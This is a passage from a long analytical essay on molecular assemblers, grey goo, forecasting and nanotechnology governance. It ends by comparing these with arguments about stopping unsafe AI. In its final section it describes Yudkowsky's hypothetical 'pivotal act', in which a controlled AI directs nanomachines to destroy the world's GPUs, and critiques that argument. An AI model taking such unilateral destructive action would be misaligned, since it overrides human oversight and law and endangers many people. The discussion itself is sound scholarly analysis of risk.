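All the scientists involved work or have worked for the company, which has filed patents and does not publish the underlying data. The images and counts are detailed enough to be convincing, but no other laboratory has repeated the work yet.

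#### How far it is from an assembler

Accuracy is one large gap between current work and Drexler's design, for which he calculated one error in 10<sup>15</sup> operations. At a 93 percent success rate per step, nine steps in a row succeed about half the time, and a hundred succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Silicon removal succeeded 163 times in a row, but that record is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2 percent. The company can repair some mistakes, which relaxes the requirement, but each repair takes time.

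Speed is another gap between the design and current work. *Nanosystems* sets a target of a million operations a second for each device. CBN has published no building speed, but its operators take a new image after every approach, and a single placement can need several approaches. If they could place one carbon pair an hour without a break, an arm like Drexler's, with 4 million atoms, would take them more than 200 years.

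The tools are also single-use. The company moves to a fresh molecule every time, whereas an assembler would have to reload its tools. No part of this system can make another part. Chemists make the molecules in ordinary flasks, and a large laboratory instrument with a vacuum chamber and a refrigerator positions them.

### DNA, proteins and small molecular machines

Drexler expected the first assemblers to be made from biological materials, and that route has produced larger and more varied structures. In DNA origami, short strands of DNA pin a long strand into a chosen shape. The strands self-assemble, so billions of copies form at once in a drop of liquid. According to a review described in *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026), researchers have moved from static shapes to moving devices for sensing and drug delivery, but the structures are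 still not stable enough and are hard to make in quantity.

In 2023 a group at New York University described a robot of folded DNA, about 100 nanometres across, that can pick up parts, line them up, weld them with ultraviolet light and make copies of itself. It is a replicator by the definition used here, but it needs ready-made DNA parts, and the experimenters drive each step by changing the temperature and the light. This outside control is close to the broadcast architecture that Freitas and Merkle recommended for safety, though the researchers used it largely because they had no way to put the controls inside the robot.

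Chemists at the University of Manchester built a simpler, artificial version of the ribosome in 2013. A ring-shaped molecule moves along a strand, collects the amino acids in its path and joins them in order. It takes about 12 hours to form each bond, while a ribosome forms 15 to 20 a second.

Drexler's 1981 claim that engineers could find proteins that fold predictably has held up better than the rest of his early argument. David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing such proteins, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for an AI system that predicts protein structures. AI programs now propose new proteins to meet given specifications, and many of these proteins fold as intended. Nobody has yet used designed proteins to build the stiff second-generation machines that Drexler expected to follow.

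| Work | Scale and speed | What an assembler would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Adding carbon to silicon (Cowie and colleagues) | 18 carbon atoms, placed two at a time at 4 kelvins | Reloadable tools, far greater speed and accuracy, more kinds of reaction |
| Removing silicon (Blue and colleagues) | About 10 atoms at up to 77 kelvins | The ability to put material back as reliably |
| Phosphorus in silicon | Single atoms | Control over which way the incoming molecule faces |
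| DNA origami | Often about 100 nanometres; billions of copies over hours | Strong bonds and rigid parts |
| Self-copying DNA robot | About 100 nanometres | The ability to make its own parts and to run its own steps |
| Manchester peptide machine | Three amino acids, at 12 hours a bond | Speed, and a way to accept new instructions |
| Designed proteins | Usually a few nanometres; living cells make them in bulk | Programmable placement of parts in stiff materials |

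The missing functions differ from row to row, but the methods do not combine easily to fill the gaps. The silicon work needs a vacuum and extreme cold, while DNA and proteins generally work in warm water. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, still described the field as early-stage and split among specialised applications with little to unite them.

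### Forecasts, AI and warning signs

Forecasts ran well ahead of all this. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty, clean up the environment and overcome disease. Drexler and Phoenix were more careful. They told Open Philanthropy that a version powerful enough to be dangerous or to change society might take less than a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. More than a decade has passed without either, so their forecast has not failed. But it gives other people little reason to hurry, because nobody has started the large programme it depends on.

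Some people now expect AI to speed up work on assemblers. AI has already made a large difference to protein design, and it is starting to run microscopes. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee have demonstrated an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Dexter's *Будущее уже наступило?* (2026) ("Has the future already arrived?"), a Russian news story, describes a "nanofabricator" that would let AI assemble matter atom by atom. The autonomous "materials factories" in the story are only planned.

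An AI operator can work all night and might choose its moves better than a person, which would help with the slow cycle of approaching and checking. It would still move one molecule at a time unless engineers built instruments with many probes. AI might help more by designing tools and reactions, but the calculations it would rely on are not yet good enough to replace experiments. In the CBN work, calculations predicted that the bond that had to break for the carbon to transfer would be very slightly stronger than the bond that had to hold. A designer who trusted that prediction might have rejected the company's best tool, but in practice the transfer nearly always worked on the prepared surface.

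People also disagree about how much warning there would be. In the 1997 Los Angeles Times interview *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, a researcher who already talked about fat and sticky fingers said that success would seem far away "until some morning you wake up and there it is in the newspaper". The people Open Philanthropy spoke to considered it extremely unlikely that a sudden advance would surprise anyone who followed the field closely, unless it came from a secret government project.

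The record since then favours the second view. CBN's scientists reported removing hydrogen, then placing carbon, then removing silicon more reliably, and anyone could follow each step in their papers. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives the formation of commercial research companies as an example of a warning sign. Such companies now exist, but Zyvex already existed by 2000, when Freitas was working there, and no assembler followed. The size and accuracy of what a company can build are better warning signs than its existence.

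### Why nobody has built one

People who know the field have offered several explanations, and they are not exclusive.

Physics or chemistry might forbid an assembler that is fast and accurate at room temperature. They don't forbid all molecular machines, since cells are full of them, and the silicon experiments show that dry, positional chemistry works in at least a few cases. But all of CBN's successes so far have been at 77 kelvins or colder, and Freitas himself suspected that some of the steps for building diamond would go wrong at room temperature. Repeating the same operations at higher and higher temperatures would test this. If errors rose steeply and new tools did not reduce them, the case for such a limit would look much stronger, although a refrigerated nanofactory might still work.

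Jones told Open Philanthropy that progress had been slow mainly because the science is hard. He also thought that ordinary research on nanoscale physics bears directly on the proposals in *Nanosystems*, so it was misleading to say that nobody had worked on them. The CBN results fit his view fairly well. The carbon paper's 47 authors had purpose-built instruments and government money, yet their largest structure would make up less than a millionth of Freitas's smallest replicator.

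A third explanation is that the early steps toward an assembler produced too little that could be sold. Chip makers could pay for each improvement in precision with the profits from the last one. The National Research Council calculated in 2006 that if chip makers kept halving their smallest features every five years or so, they would reach atomic scale in about 40 years. It warned that they might stop if smaller devices were no longer profitable. DNA and protein research had a market in medicine. A crude assembler that could place a few hundred atoms would have been a scientific triumph, but it would have had almost no buyers. CBN now hopes to make parts for molecular electronics and quantum devices, where a few well-placed atoms could be valuable.

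Drexler's explanation is that the fear of grey goo made the subject an embarrassment, so the people who ran the American programme kept it out. There is some evidence for this. According to Baum, Smalley believed that talk of the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology, which gave him and his allies a motive to declare assemblers impossible. The 2015 US budget gave the National Nanotechnology Initiative more than $1.5 billion, whereas in 2013 the Foresight Institute had an income of $814,135 and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194. According to The New Atlantis, politicians thought they were paying for Drexler's vision when they voted for the programme.

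The taboo probably deprived the field of some money and talent, but it is not a full explanation. Japan, China and the European countries also had large nanotechnology programmes, and the embarrassment of officials in Washington should have given at least one of them an opportunity. Drexler also contributed to the problem by publishing his warnings for general readers six years before the technical case, so many scientists first met the idea as a story about the end of the world.

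Funding the field would be the best way to test these explanations. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge it, which is about a tenth of what the American programme received in 2015 alone. If a programme of that size made quick progress, neglect would look like a large part of the explanation. If it stalled, difficulty would look like a large part instead. If progress sped up only after somebody found a paying customer, the lack of products would be the more likely cause.

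CBN is already a small version of this experiment. To get from 18 atoms to the 4 million in Drexler's arm, its largest structure would have to double in size about 18 times. At one doubling a year, that would take until about 2044, and accuracy and speed would also have to improve enormously. The next few years should be informative, though less so about the past. Fast progress now would not prove that the same money would have worked in 2000, because CBN has far better computers and instruments than anyone had then.

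Nobody stopped assemblers by force or by law. No country built an active shield, signed a treaty against replicators, inspected laboratories for them or attacked a rival's research, and the Foresight Guidelines were voluntary. The Canadian government helped pay for the most advanced work. If Drexler is right about the taboo, embarrassment slowed the technology more than any deliberate attempt to control it did.

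## What forty years without the technology can and cannot show

In 2026, forty years after *Engines of Creation*, there is still no assembler. This refutes much less than Drexler's whole argument. He claimed that people can build replicators and that the breakthrough was near enough to start preparing for it. The rest of his argument is conditional. If replicators come, a release could ruin the biosphere before any defence is ready, so somebody will need a shield.

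Forty years without the technology are evidence only about whether it is feasible and how soon it might arrive. If a building goes forty years without a fire, anyone who predicted a fire within a decade was wrong, but nobody has learned whether the sprinklers work. Urgency is now much weaker than it was in 1986 and Capability is somewhat weaker, while Harm and Defence lag are about as strong. What people have learned about those last two steps since then came from calculations such as Freitas's.

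### How far the wait should move a forecast

An illustrative calculation shows how much the absence of assemblers should change someone's mind. Suppose that in 1986 a person gave equal weight to three possibilities. Assemblers would come soon, after an average wait of 20 years; or late, after an average wait of 200 years; or never. Suppose also that the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year. If the average wait is m years, the probability of seeing no breakthrough in t years is

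P(no arrival) = e<sup>−t/m</sup>

For t = 40, this gives a probability of 0.14 for "soon" and 0.82 for "late". The probability for "never" is 1. By Bayes' rule, the person multiplies each starting weight by the matching probability and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

| Possibility | Weight in 1986 | Probability of 40 years without assemblers | Weight in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon (average wait 20 years) | 33% | 0.14 | 7% |
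| Late (average wait 200 years) | 33% | 0.82 | 42% |
| Never | 33% | 1 | 51% |

Forty years without assemblers is strong evidence against the prediction that they would arrive soon, but it barely helps distinguish between their arriving late and never arriving. On these assumptions, "never" would become twice as likely as "late" only if there were still no assemblers in about 2125.

By the same numbers, the chance that assemblers arrive within the following 20 years fell from about 24 percent in 1986 to about 8 percent in 2026. An 8 percent chance would still be worrying for something that might destroy the biosphere.

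The answer depends on the starting weights. An enthusiast who gave "soon" 80 percent in 1986, and split the rest equally, should now give it about 37 percent. The answer also depends on what counts as a year of trying. Drexler and Phoenix's forecast of under a decade assumed a large investment, which nobody made. If the forty years included only five years of serious effort, the person who started with equal weights should still give "soon" about 28 percent. Richard Jones, who thinks ordinary nanoscale physics already bears on Drexler's proposals, would presumably count many more than five years.

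A fuller calculation would also include what researchers have achieved in the meantime. The Canadian work on placing carbon should shift some probability from "never" to "late", because such results are more likely if assemblers are possible.

Suppose the same person also thought there was a 60 percent chance that replicators, if they came, would come before a defence against them. Forty years without replicators are equally likely whether or not the defence would lag behind them, so that estimate should stay at 60 percent. But if we assume, pessimistically, that dangerous replicators would immediately follow assemblers, the chance of facing them undefended within the next 20 years would have fallen from about 15 percent in 1986 to about 5 percent now.

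The lag could be less likely if replicators arrive late, because defenders might by then have better sensors and faster laboratories. If the chance of a lag were 70 percent for an early arrival and 50 percent for a late one, the wait so far might lower the overall chance from 60 to about 53 percent. The wait could therefore slightly weaken the case for a shield, but only on the added assumption that defences will improve in this way.

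### When an "if" becomes a "when"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thought that ethicists were giving far too much attention to possibilities of this kind. In *If and Then* (2007), he describes a pattern in their arguments. A sentence opens with a technology that might be possible and ends with a consequence that people must deal with now. By the end, the writer is treating the technology as certain.

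One of his examples is the argument that if molecular manufacturing were achievable within 20 to 50 years, people must prepare for an age of global abundance and reorganise their economies. His clearest example is about ageing. It is reasonable to say that if doctors could ever make people immortal, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. Some enthusiasts shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder.

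Drexler's argument is open to the same criticism. Drexler starts with machines that the laws of physics seem to permit and soon claims that others will build them whatever any one group decides. Nordmann thought that many promises about nanotechnology rested on confusing what the laws of nature allow with what people can engineer. Bostrom's case for pre-emptive force is more careful, because he openly asks readers to suppose that a laboratory has already built an assembler. But to act on his reasoning, a government would have to decide that a laboratory really had built one.

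Nordmann contrasted the debate about nanotechnology with the one about global warming, in which politicians and the public first asked whether the warming was real and then what could slow it. He noted that nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water. The equivalent for nanotechnology would have been to first ask what laboratories could do and what would have to happen next, and only then debate who should own the shield.

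#### Is attention really scarce?

Nordmann also argued that ethical concern is a scarce resource, which people should not waste on "incredible futures" while present technologies need attention. Richard Jones applied this argument to molecular nanotechnology in his blog post *Against nanoethics*.

There is some evidence that present problems received too little attention. Bill Joy's warning about replicators had been famous for two years by 2002, when Vicki Colvin, who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, looked for studies of whether manufactured nanomaterials were poisonous. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* (2007) recounts that her team was stunned to find none, although the field was producing more than 12,000 citations a year.

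This does not show that one caused the other. The people who wrote about grey goo were mostly engineers, programmers and philosophers, who would not otherwise have been studying the toxicity of particles. Dozens of toxicology studies followed within a few years, while people were still arguing about replicators. The Royal Society's report did not neglect particles in favour of grey goo either. Legislators and journalists probably have the least attention to spare, since they can follow only a few technical worries at a time.

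The New Atlantis similarly criticizes the timing of nanoethics. Bioethics developed around existing medical practices, whereas much of nanoethics was about machines that might be impossible. In 2007 the US government was spending about $1.4 billion a year on nanotechnology, none of it on such machines. But Congress had required that some of the money go to studying social concerns, including AI that exceeds human ability.

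#### Where Nordmann's rule is too strict

Nordmann's rule would have screened out human-level artificial intelligence as well as assemblers. He criticised a 2006 essay in which Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without such intelligence was "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann considered this a trick that turned uncertainty into a reason for taking something seriously. Machine intelligence has advanced enormously since then, and 24 years of Bostrom's period remain. By treating the two technologies alike, the rule would have spared people a great deal of worry about assemblers but left them unprepared for artificial intelligence.

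He had no objection to stories about molecular manufacturing if people used them to think about their own values, as philosophers use thought experiments without believing them. He also said that people could recognise a reasonable extrapolation by checking whether somebody is paying for research based on it. By that test, assemblers deserved little attention in 2007 and deserve somewhat more now that the Canadian government is helping to pay for mechanosynthesis. The test is sensible for open research, but it would miss a secret programme, the possibility that worried Drexler's critics as well as his supporters.

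The philosopher Armin Grunwald took a middle position. He thought speculation had a place in thinking about future technologies, as long as people made clear what kind of knowledge it rested on. But he did not count it as applied ethics, which guides decisions. By this distinction, a scenario about replicators can be well worth exploring without justifying laboratory inspections.

### Unlikely but grave

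The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that speculation was not the real problem. She thought people should concentrate on what was most valuable, which is not always what is most likely. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018), Umbrello and Baum use two of her reasons to argue for studying assemblers early.

A young field is easier to steer than an established one. Once institutions and careers are built around it, scientists and funders have a stake in continuing it, even if somebody finds that it is dangerous. But people know least about a technology when they could most easily control it. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology in 1980.

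Roache's other reason is that an improbable outcome can deserve attention if it would be bad enough. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people means an average of eight million deaths. Few of the present problems that Nordmann wanted ethicists to work on are that large.

This is a good reply to the claim that nobody should think about unlikely disasters, but it helps less in deciding how much to think about them. The value of the thinking also depends on whether it changes anything, and a person in 1990 could do very little about replicators that nobody knew how to build. The multiplication requires a probability, and nobody had one for grey goo that deserved much trust. If any sufficiently terrible story counts, however weak the evidence, the rule gives no way to choose among the many that people can invent.

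Nordmann and Roache disagree less about nanotechnology than about how to decide which scenarios deserve attention. He would first ask whether a scenario is credible, while she would weigh its likelihood and consequences together. Her approach seems better for deciding what a few researchers should study, because a wasted year of study is a small loss. His is useful when somebody proposes to restrict what other people may do, because the scenario behind the restriction would first have to be shown to be credible.

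### How little anyone could quantify

Steven Umbrello and Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, tried to work out whether atomically precise manufacturing would be good or bad for the world overall, which would help to decide whether anyone should pay for the research. They wrote the total value as a sum:

V = G + ε + M + Σ + A + S + X

The terms stand for the technology's effects on general wealth (G), the environment (ε), military affairs (M), other surveillance (Σ), artificial intelligence (A) and space travel (S), plus anything else (X). They did not put a number on any of them, because they considered each one too complex and ambiguous. Instead they discussed whether each was likely to be positive or negative:

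| Term | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Modestly positive | Cheaper goods, but extra wealth adds less to the lives of people who are already rich |
| Environment | Very positive | Cheap solar power and removal of carbon dioxide from the air |
| Military affairs | Uncertain, perhaps positive | Precise weapons might replace nuclear ones, but small groups could build arsenals |
| Other surveillance | Unclear | Better security, but also better tools for oppression |
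| Artificial intelligence | Negative, perhaps very | Faster computers could leave less time to make an advanced AI safe |
| Space travel | Positive, not urgent | Lighter and cheaper equipment |
| Anything else | Unknown | |

Umbrello and Baum leaned towards judging the net effect of nanotechnology positive, mainly because of climate change, but could not reach a definitive conclusion. They warned that the net effect could be negative if the dangers from AI or from violent groups proved large. They also noted that Bostrom, in arguing for developing AI before nanotechnology, assumes that nanotechnology would be harmful on balance without an AI to guide it, and they saw no basis for assuming this in advance.

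The largest benefit they described for molecular manufacturing already looks smaller. They wrote that solar panels could not yet compete with fossil fuels in most of the world and that molecular manufacturing might make the panels cheap. Ordinary factories have since made solar power one of the cheapest sources of new electricity in many countries. Anyone assessing a distant technology has to guess how competing technologies will develop, and their guess about solar power is out of date after only eight years.

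Umbrello and Baum gave grey goo, the danger that started the debate, one paragraph near the end of their analysis. They thought it too unlikely to matter, because a replicator would be hard to build and few people want to destroy all life. This may be right, but it is hard to reconcile with their use of Roache's argument that unlikely disasters can matter if they are big enough. They gave no probability for either grey goo or an attack by a violent group, but if goo would kill everyone and the attack would kill one person in a hundred, goo would have to be less than a hundredth as likely as the attack to matter less.

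The assessment is more useful for showing how much remained unknown than for judging the technology. After three decades of argument, two careful authors could not say with confidence whether it would do more good than harm. Someone choosing which research to fund can tolerate that uncertainty, but a government would need to know far more before using force to stop other countries' research.

### What failed predictions reveal about forecasters

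People have also used the technology's absence to judge those who predicted it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that readers should not give special weight to Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that unsafe AI is almost certain to kill everyone. He gave several examples of forecasts he considered overconfident, the first being Yudkowsky's belief in the late 1990s that nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default.

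Garfinkel thought this example was informative because the two beliefs are so alike. In both cases Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone. He had also thought hard about nanotechnology and helped to found an institute partly because of it. Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky was only about twenty at the time and had since disavowed his early work in general terms. Garfinkel also called his own examples cherry-picked and said there was about a 50 percent chance that he would later want to correct something in the post.

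How a failed prediction was selected strongly affects what it shows about the forecaster. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful forecaster's bold predictions come true 80 percent of the time and an overconfident forecaster's only 40 percent. A reader who starts out thinking a forecaster is equally likely to be either sort, and sees one randomly chosen prediction fail, should become 75 percent confident that the forecaster is overconfident. But if a critic searches through ten predictions and reports a failure, the reader should move only from 50 to about 53 percent, because even a careful forecaster would have at least one failure 89 percent of the time.

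Garfinkel's examples are stronger than mistakes picked at random would be, because Yudkowsky built years of work on the nanotechnology forecast. Garfinkel later said that he had first meant to describe the examples as the main beliefs behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but dropped that claim because he was not sure he could defend it. He also accepted that he had not properly supported his conclusion about how far to defer to Yudkowsky, and that he could have presented the post as just some evidence on the question.

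One critic compared Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast to a bad high-school essay that anybody might have written. Garfinkel replied that very few people of that age decide that a technology will kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to deal with it. The reply is convincing, but Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky's actions also showed unusual initiative.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a more substantial objection. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but argued that a mixed track record is unavoidable for people who break new ground. Most people with cleaner records have never made a large claim about anything new. In Ngo's view, readers should use such thinkers mainly to learn which ideas deserve attention, and worry less about their exact probabilities.

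Another participant answered that exact probabilities matter a great deal to anyone deciding how to spend money. If AI has a 99.99 percent chance of killing everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic would save humanity's future in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is 50 percent, it would in one case in two, which makes work on pandemics 5,000 times as valuable for humanity's future.

People who followed Drexler's and Yudkowsky's general concerns in 2000 would have learned early about self-copying technologies and the difficulty of defending against them, though anyone who planned their life around a nanotechnological war before 2015 would have made poor decisions. But a forecaster's record is mainly useful to readers who cannot check the argument for themselves. The argument that defences would lag behind attacks never depended on Yudkowsky's dates, so it would be a mistake to reject it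 because he expected assemblers too soon.

### The price of acting early

Nobody carried out the most drastic plans for controlling nanotechnology, so those plans never did their full harm. If the great powers had adopted pre-emptive control in the 1980s, inspectors would have spent forty years searching laboratories for a machine that did not exist. They would also have had to monitor much of biology and chemistry, because Drexler thought that assemblers would develop from ordinary biochemistry. A war to close a suspicious laboratory would have killed people to prevent a disaster that was not about to happen.

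Early rules can also target a design that is later abandoned. The Foresight Guidelines began as limits on tiny replicators that Drexler later dropped from his plans. Because the code was voluntary, Jacobstein could rewrite it in a few months. A treaty based on the same design would have been much harder to change, and inspectors might have kept checking for artificial vitamins and copy counters after the real concern had moved to nanofactories that could make weapons.

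False alarms also make later warnings less believable. Garfinkel worried that exaggerated fears about AI could make a whole community seem irrational and discourage capable people from joining it. He added in his reflections that somebody who believed the end was near might do something drastic and harmful. Nanotechnology had a similar problem in the taboo that Drexler blamed on grey goo. Warnings are easy to publish, but nobody can take one back once a frightening phrase has caught on.

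### The price of waiting

Waiting would have been disastrous if Drexler had been right about the speed of the breakthrough. A defence might take ten years to design, and a nation that started only when the first free-living replicator appeared would have no defence in the meantime. Roache's point about inertia also applies, because by the time the danger was obvious, companies and armies might depend on the technology and resist any limits.

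So far, waiting has done little harm. The field has advanced through small published steps, and what people learned in the meantime improved later plans, as with the move to nanofactories. But this record covers only a period of slow progress, and it does not guarantee that later steps will be slow too.

A simple rule brings the two costs together. Acting now, instead of at the next review, is worthwhile if

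p × L × r > C

Here p is the chance that the danger arrives before the next review, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss that only early action could prevent, and C is the cost of acting. In the illustrative forecast above, p for a ten-year review was about 15 percent in 1986 and is about 5 percent now. If the loss is 1,000 units and early action would prevent a tenth of it, acting was worth up to 15 units in 1986 and is worth up to 5 today. In both years, that justifies a study costing one unit but not a system of control costing 50.

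C should include the enormous losses that drastic action can bring. A strike on a nuclear power could start a nuclear war, and Umbrello and Baum warn that an oppressive world government with advanced surveillance might be very hard to remove. When C includes these dangers, a very large L is not enough to justify force, even if L is human extinction, which can seem to justify anything.

### Preparation and coercion

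The rule favours measures that are cheap and easy to stop. Governments or charities could pay for a regular public review of what molecular machines can do, experiments on error rates at higher temperatures, theoretical studies of defences, and Freitas's proposed satellite watch for unexplained heat. If assemblers proved impossible, the funders would have lost a little money and might have gained useful science.

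A modest legal duty can also impose little burden. The New Atlantis describes a 2006 ordinance in Berkeley, California, that required companies working with nanomaterials there to disclose what they were doing. It calls anything stricter "regulating from ignorance". Disclosure reduces the ignorance without stopping the work, and a city can repeal the requirement quickly.

Coercive control is different because acting on a mistaken forecast harms people who never accepted it. It is also hard to undo, since an inspectorate with wide powers may find reasons to keep them and nobody can reverse a bombing. Such measures therefore need evidence about a particular machine in a particular place, and that evidence is likely to be poor.

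Suppose that one country in a hundred has a secret replicator programme, and that an intelligence service detects 90 percent of real programmes but wrongly accuses 5 percent of innocent countries. In 10,000 assessments, it would make 90 correct accusations and 495 wrong ones. Only about 15 percent of the accused countries would be guilty, so if the accuser attacked every time, most of its attacks would be on innocent countries.

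#### What could justify moving from one to the other

A government that starts with cheap preparation needs to know when to do more. Most of the plans from 1986 to 2007 included no clear signal for this. Bostrom came closest by treating a working assembler as the start of the emergency, but his looser definition of aggression undercut that signal.

A good trigger would be something that outsiders can observe, and it would measure what machines can do. Dates are poor triggers, as the missed forecasts show, and so is the founding of a company. Governments would also do better to agree on the triggers in advance, before anyone knows which country will reach them first. One possible ladder, offered as an illustration, follows the abilities that present machines lack:

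| Observed ability | Response it could support |
|---|---|
| A machine reloads its own tools and places thousands of molecules without human repair | Laboratories must report their progress and failures |
| A machine makes working parts for another machine of its own kind | Licences, protection against theft, and a funded programme to test defences |
| A machine copies itself completely from supplied chemicals | International inspection and limits on who may own one |
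| Somebody is building a replicator that can live on natural materials | A compulsory shutdown, with force only if everything else fails |

Nobody has achieved what the top row describes. The self-copying DNA robot of 2023 does not meet the description in the third row, because it does not build its own parts from simple chemicals.

The ladder works only if each response takes less time than the gap before the next danger. Inspection agencies take years to negotiate, while the step from a self-copying factory to a dangerous replicator could take much less time, especially for a state with many factories and a design already prepared. A government that expects a short gap would have to start the slow work one or two rows earlier. It could draft an inspection treaty and test defences while machines were still making only parts, but not use compulsory powers until somebody could show that a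 machine copied itself. A secret programme could still advance several rows without setting off any trigger based on published results.

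## How the argument compares with the case for stopping unsafe AI

In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted to build a friendly AI quickly because he was afraid of nanotechnology. By 2022 he was far more afraid of AI, and his usual example of how a safe AI might stop the unsafe ones was a swarm of nanomachines that destroys computer chips. His argument closely resembles Drexler's for a leading force with an active shield. Some of his premises, unlike any of Drexler's, now rest on evidence about existing machines, but no one has built the machine that would end the danger.

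### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky made the case for stopping unsafe AI in a long list of reasons why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. He began by noting that GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, are everywhere and that researchers keep finding better methods. He expected that two years after one developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If all the leading developers held back, weaker ones would gain the same ability later, unless the whole world stopped improving both chips and software.

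He therefore thought that building an AI that is safe because it is weak would not be enough. He wrote that a sponge is also very safe, but building one does not stop another company from destroying the world six months later. The first developer with a powerful AI under control would have to use it for a "pivotal act", one large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

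His usual example of a pivotal act is burning all the GPUs. He did not recommend it, because the nanomachines would have to find chips in a complicated open environment, which would make the AI directing them needlessly hard to control. He said that every pivotal act he knew of was outside what people would currently discuss in politics, so he chose one he could honestly say he did not recommend. The example shows roughly how powerful he thought the AI would have to be.

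The chip burner is in effect an active shield with an easier target. Chips do not hide or copy themselves, so the machines would not have to outgrow them as they would replicators. But the machines would have to destroy nearly every large cluster of chips, including spares in storage, and keep factories from replacing them. Otherwise they would cause only a costly delay. Sabotage has fallen well short of that even on a much smaller scale. Stuxnet, a computer worm designed for one type of equipment in Iran's nuclear programme, destroyed perhaps a tenth of the country's centrifuges. A company that attacked the world's computers would also be breaking the law almost everywhere, and its government might arrest the staff and seize the AI.

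Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AI that could carry out a pivotal act with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. This makes sense only if the alternative is even worse. An action with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone roughly halves the risk of extinction if that risk is otherwise 99 percent, but makes extinction five times as likely if the risk is otherwise 10 percent. The developer would have to estimate the risk both with and without the action, probably in a hurry and with a strong interest in the answer.

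### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom described the underlying worry in general terms in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), three years before Yudkowsky's list. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

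Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. In his scenario, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, finds that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. A ban on physics would fail because somebody would leak the secret or rediscover it. Governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some, and many cities would be destroyed. Bostrom considers it luck that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

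His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes;
- the world cannot reliably solve problems that need cooperation between states, especially when their security is at stake;
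- people and states have widely varying motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means that at least 15 percent of the world's population dies, or that global output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The nanotechnology debate included three of the four kinds of vulnerability Bostrom describes. Accidental grey goo would be a hidden danger that well-meaning people release by mistake. A hobbyist with a replicator would be like a hobbyist who could easily make a nuclear bomb. In Gubrud's arms race, powerful states have an incentive to cause destruction because each side gains by striking first. In the fourth kind, many small harms add up, as in a much worse version of global warming. Bostrom says both atomically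 precise manufacturing and AI might reward a first strike. He adds that a race to build superintelligence could force the leading developer to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

#### Policing the world in advance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technology, change people's motives, police individuals extremely well, or govern the world effectively. He thinks the first two can help only in limited ways. If one person in a million would use an easy weapon of mass destruction, there are about 8,000 such people. Halving their number might do little good, because nobody knows how many it would take to devastate civilisation. If the answer lies between one and 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the number of attackers would lower the risk by only about 6 percentage points.

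The remaining options are policing and global governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI watches the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of the world's output. Controlling some dangers would also require an authority able to overrule states. Under his hypothesis, one dominant superpower could in theory fill that role, much like Drexler's leading force, but it would not have to be democratic.

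He also challenges waiting for clear triggers before using coercion. A dangerous discovery might give the world only hours or days to respond, but a surveillance system would take years to build. He suggests that governments might build the system early and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism" and recommends starting with narrower measures, such as closer control of DNA synthesis.

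This is a better reason for acting early than Drexler had. A shield against replicators is useless if nobody builds replicators, but general surveillance might catch whichever black ball comes first. But it would also give a government the means to oppress people, whether or not a black ball ever comes. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of his remedies and leaves others to weigh them, so his paper gives a reason for the remedies but not a complete case.

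The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way, and in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018) he also warned against relying too much on governance. The chapter *Existential Risk and Science Governance* criticises the assumption that only formal, top-down oversight can control dangerous science, and points to civil disobedience as a way for the public to object to government policy. Protest can change what a government or a company does, as it did with some nuclear policies, but it would not stop a hobbyist who could easily make a bomb. Protest is more relevant to AI as long as the developers are large companies with staff, customers and neighbours.

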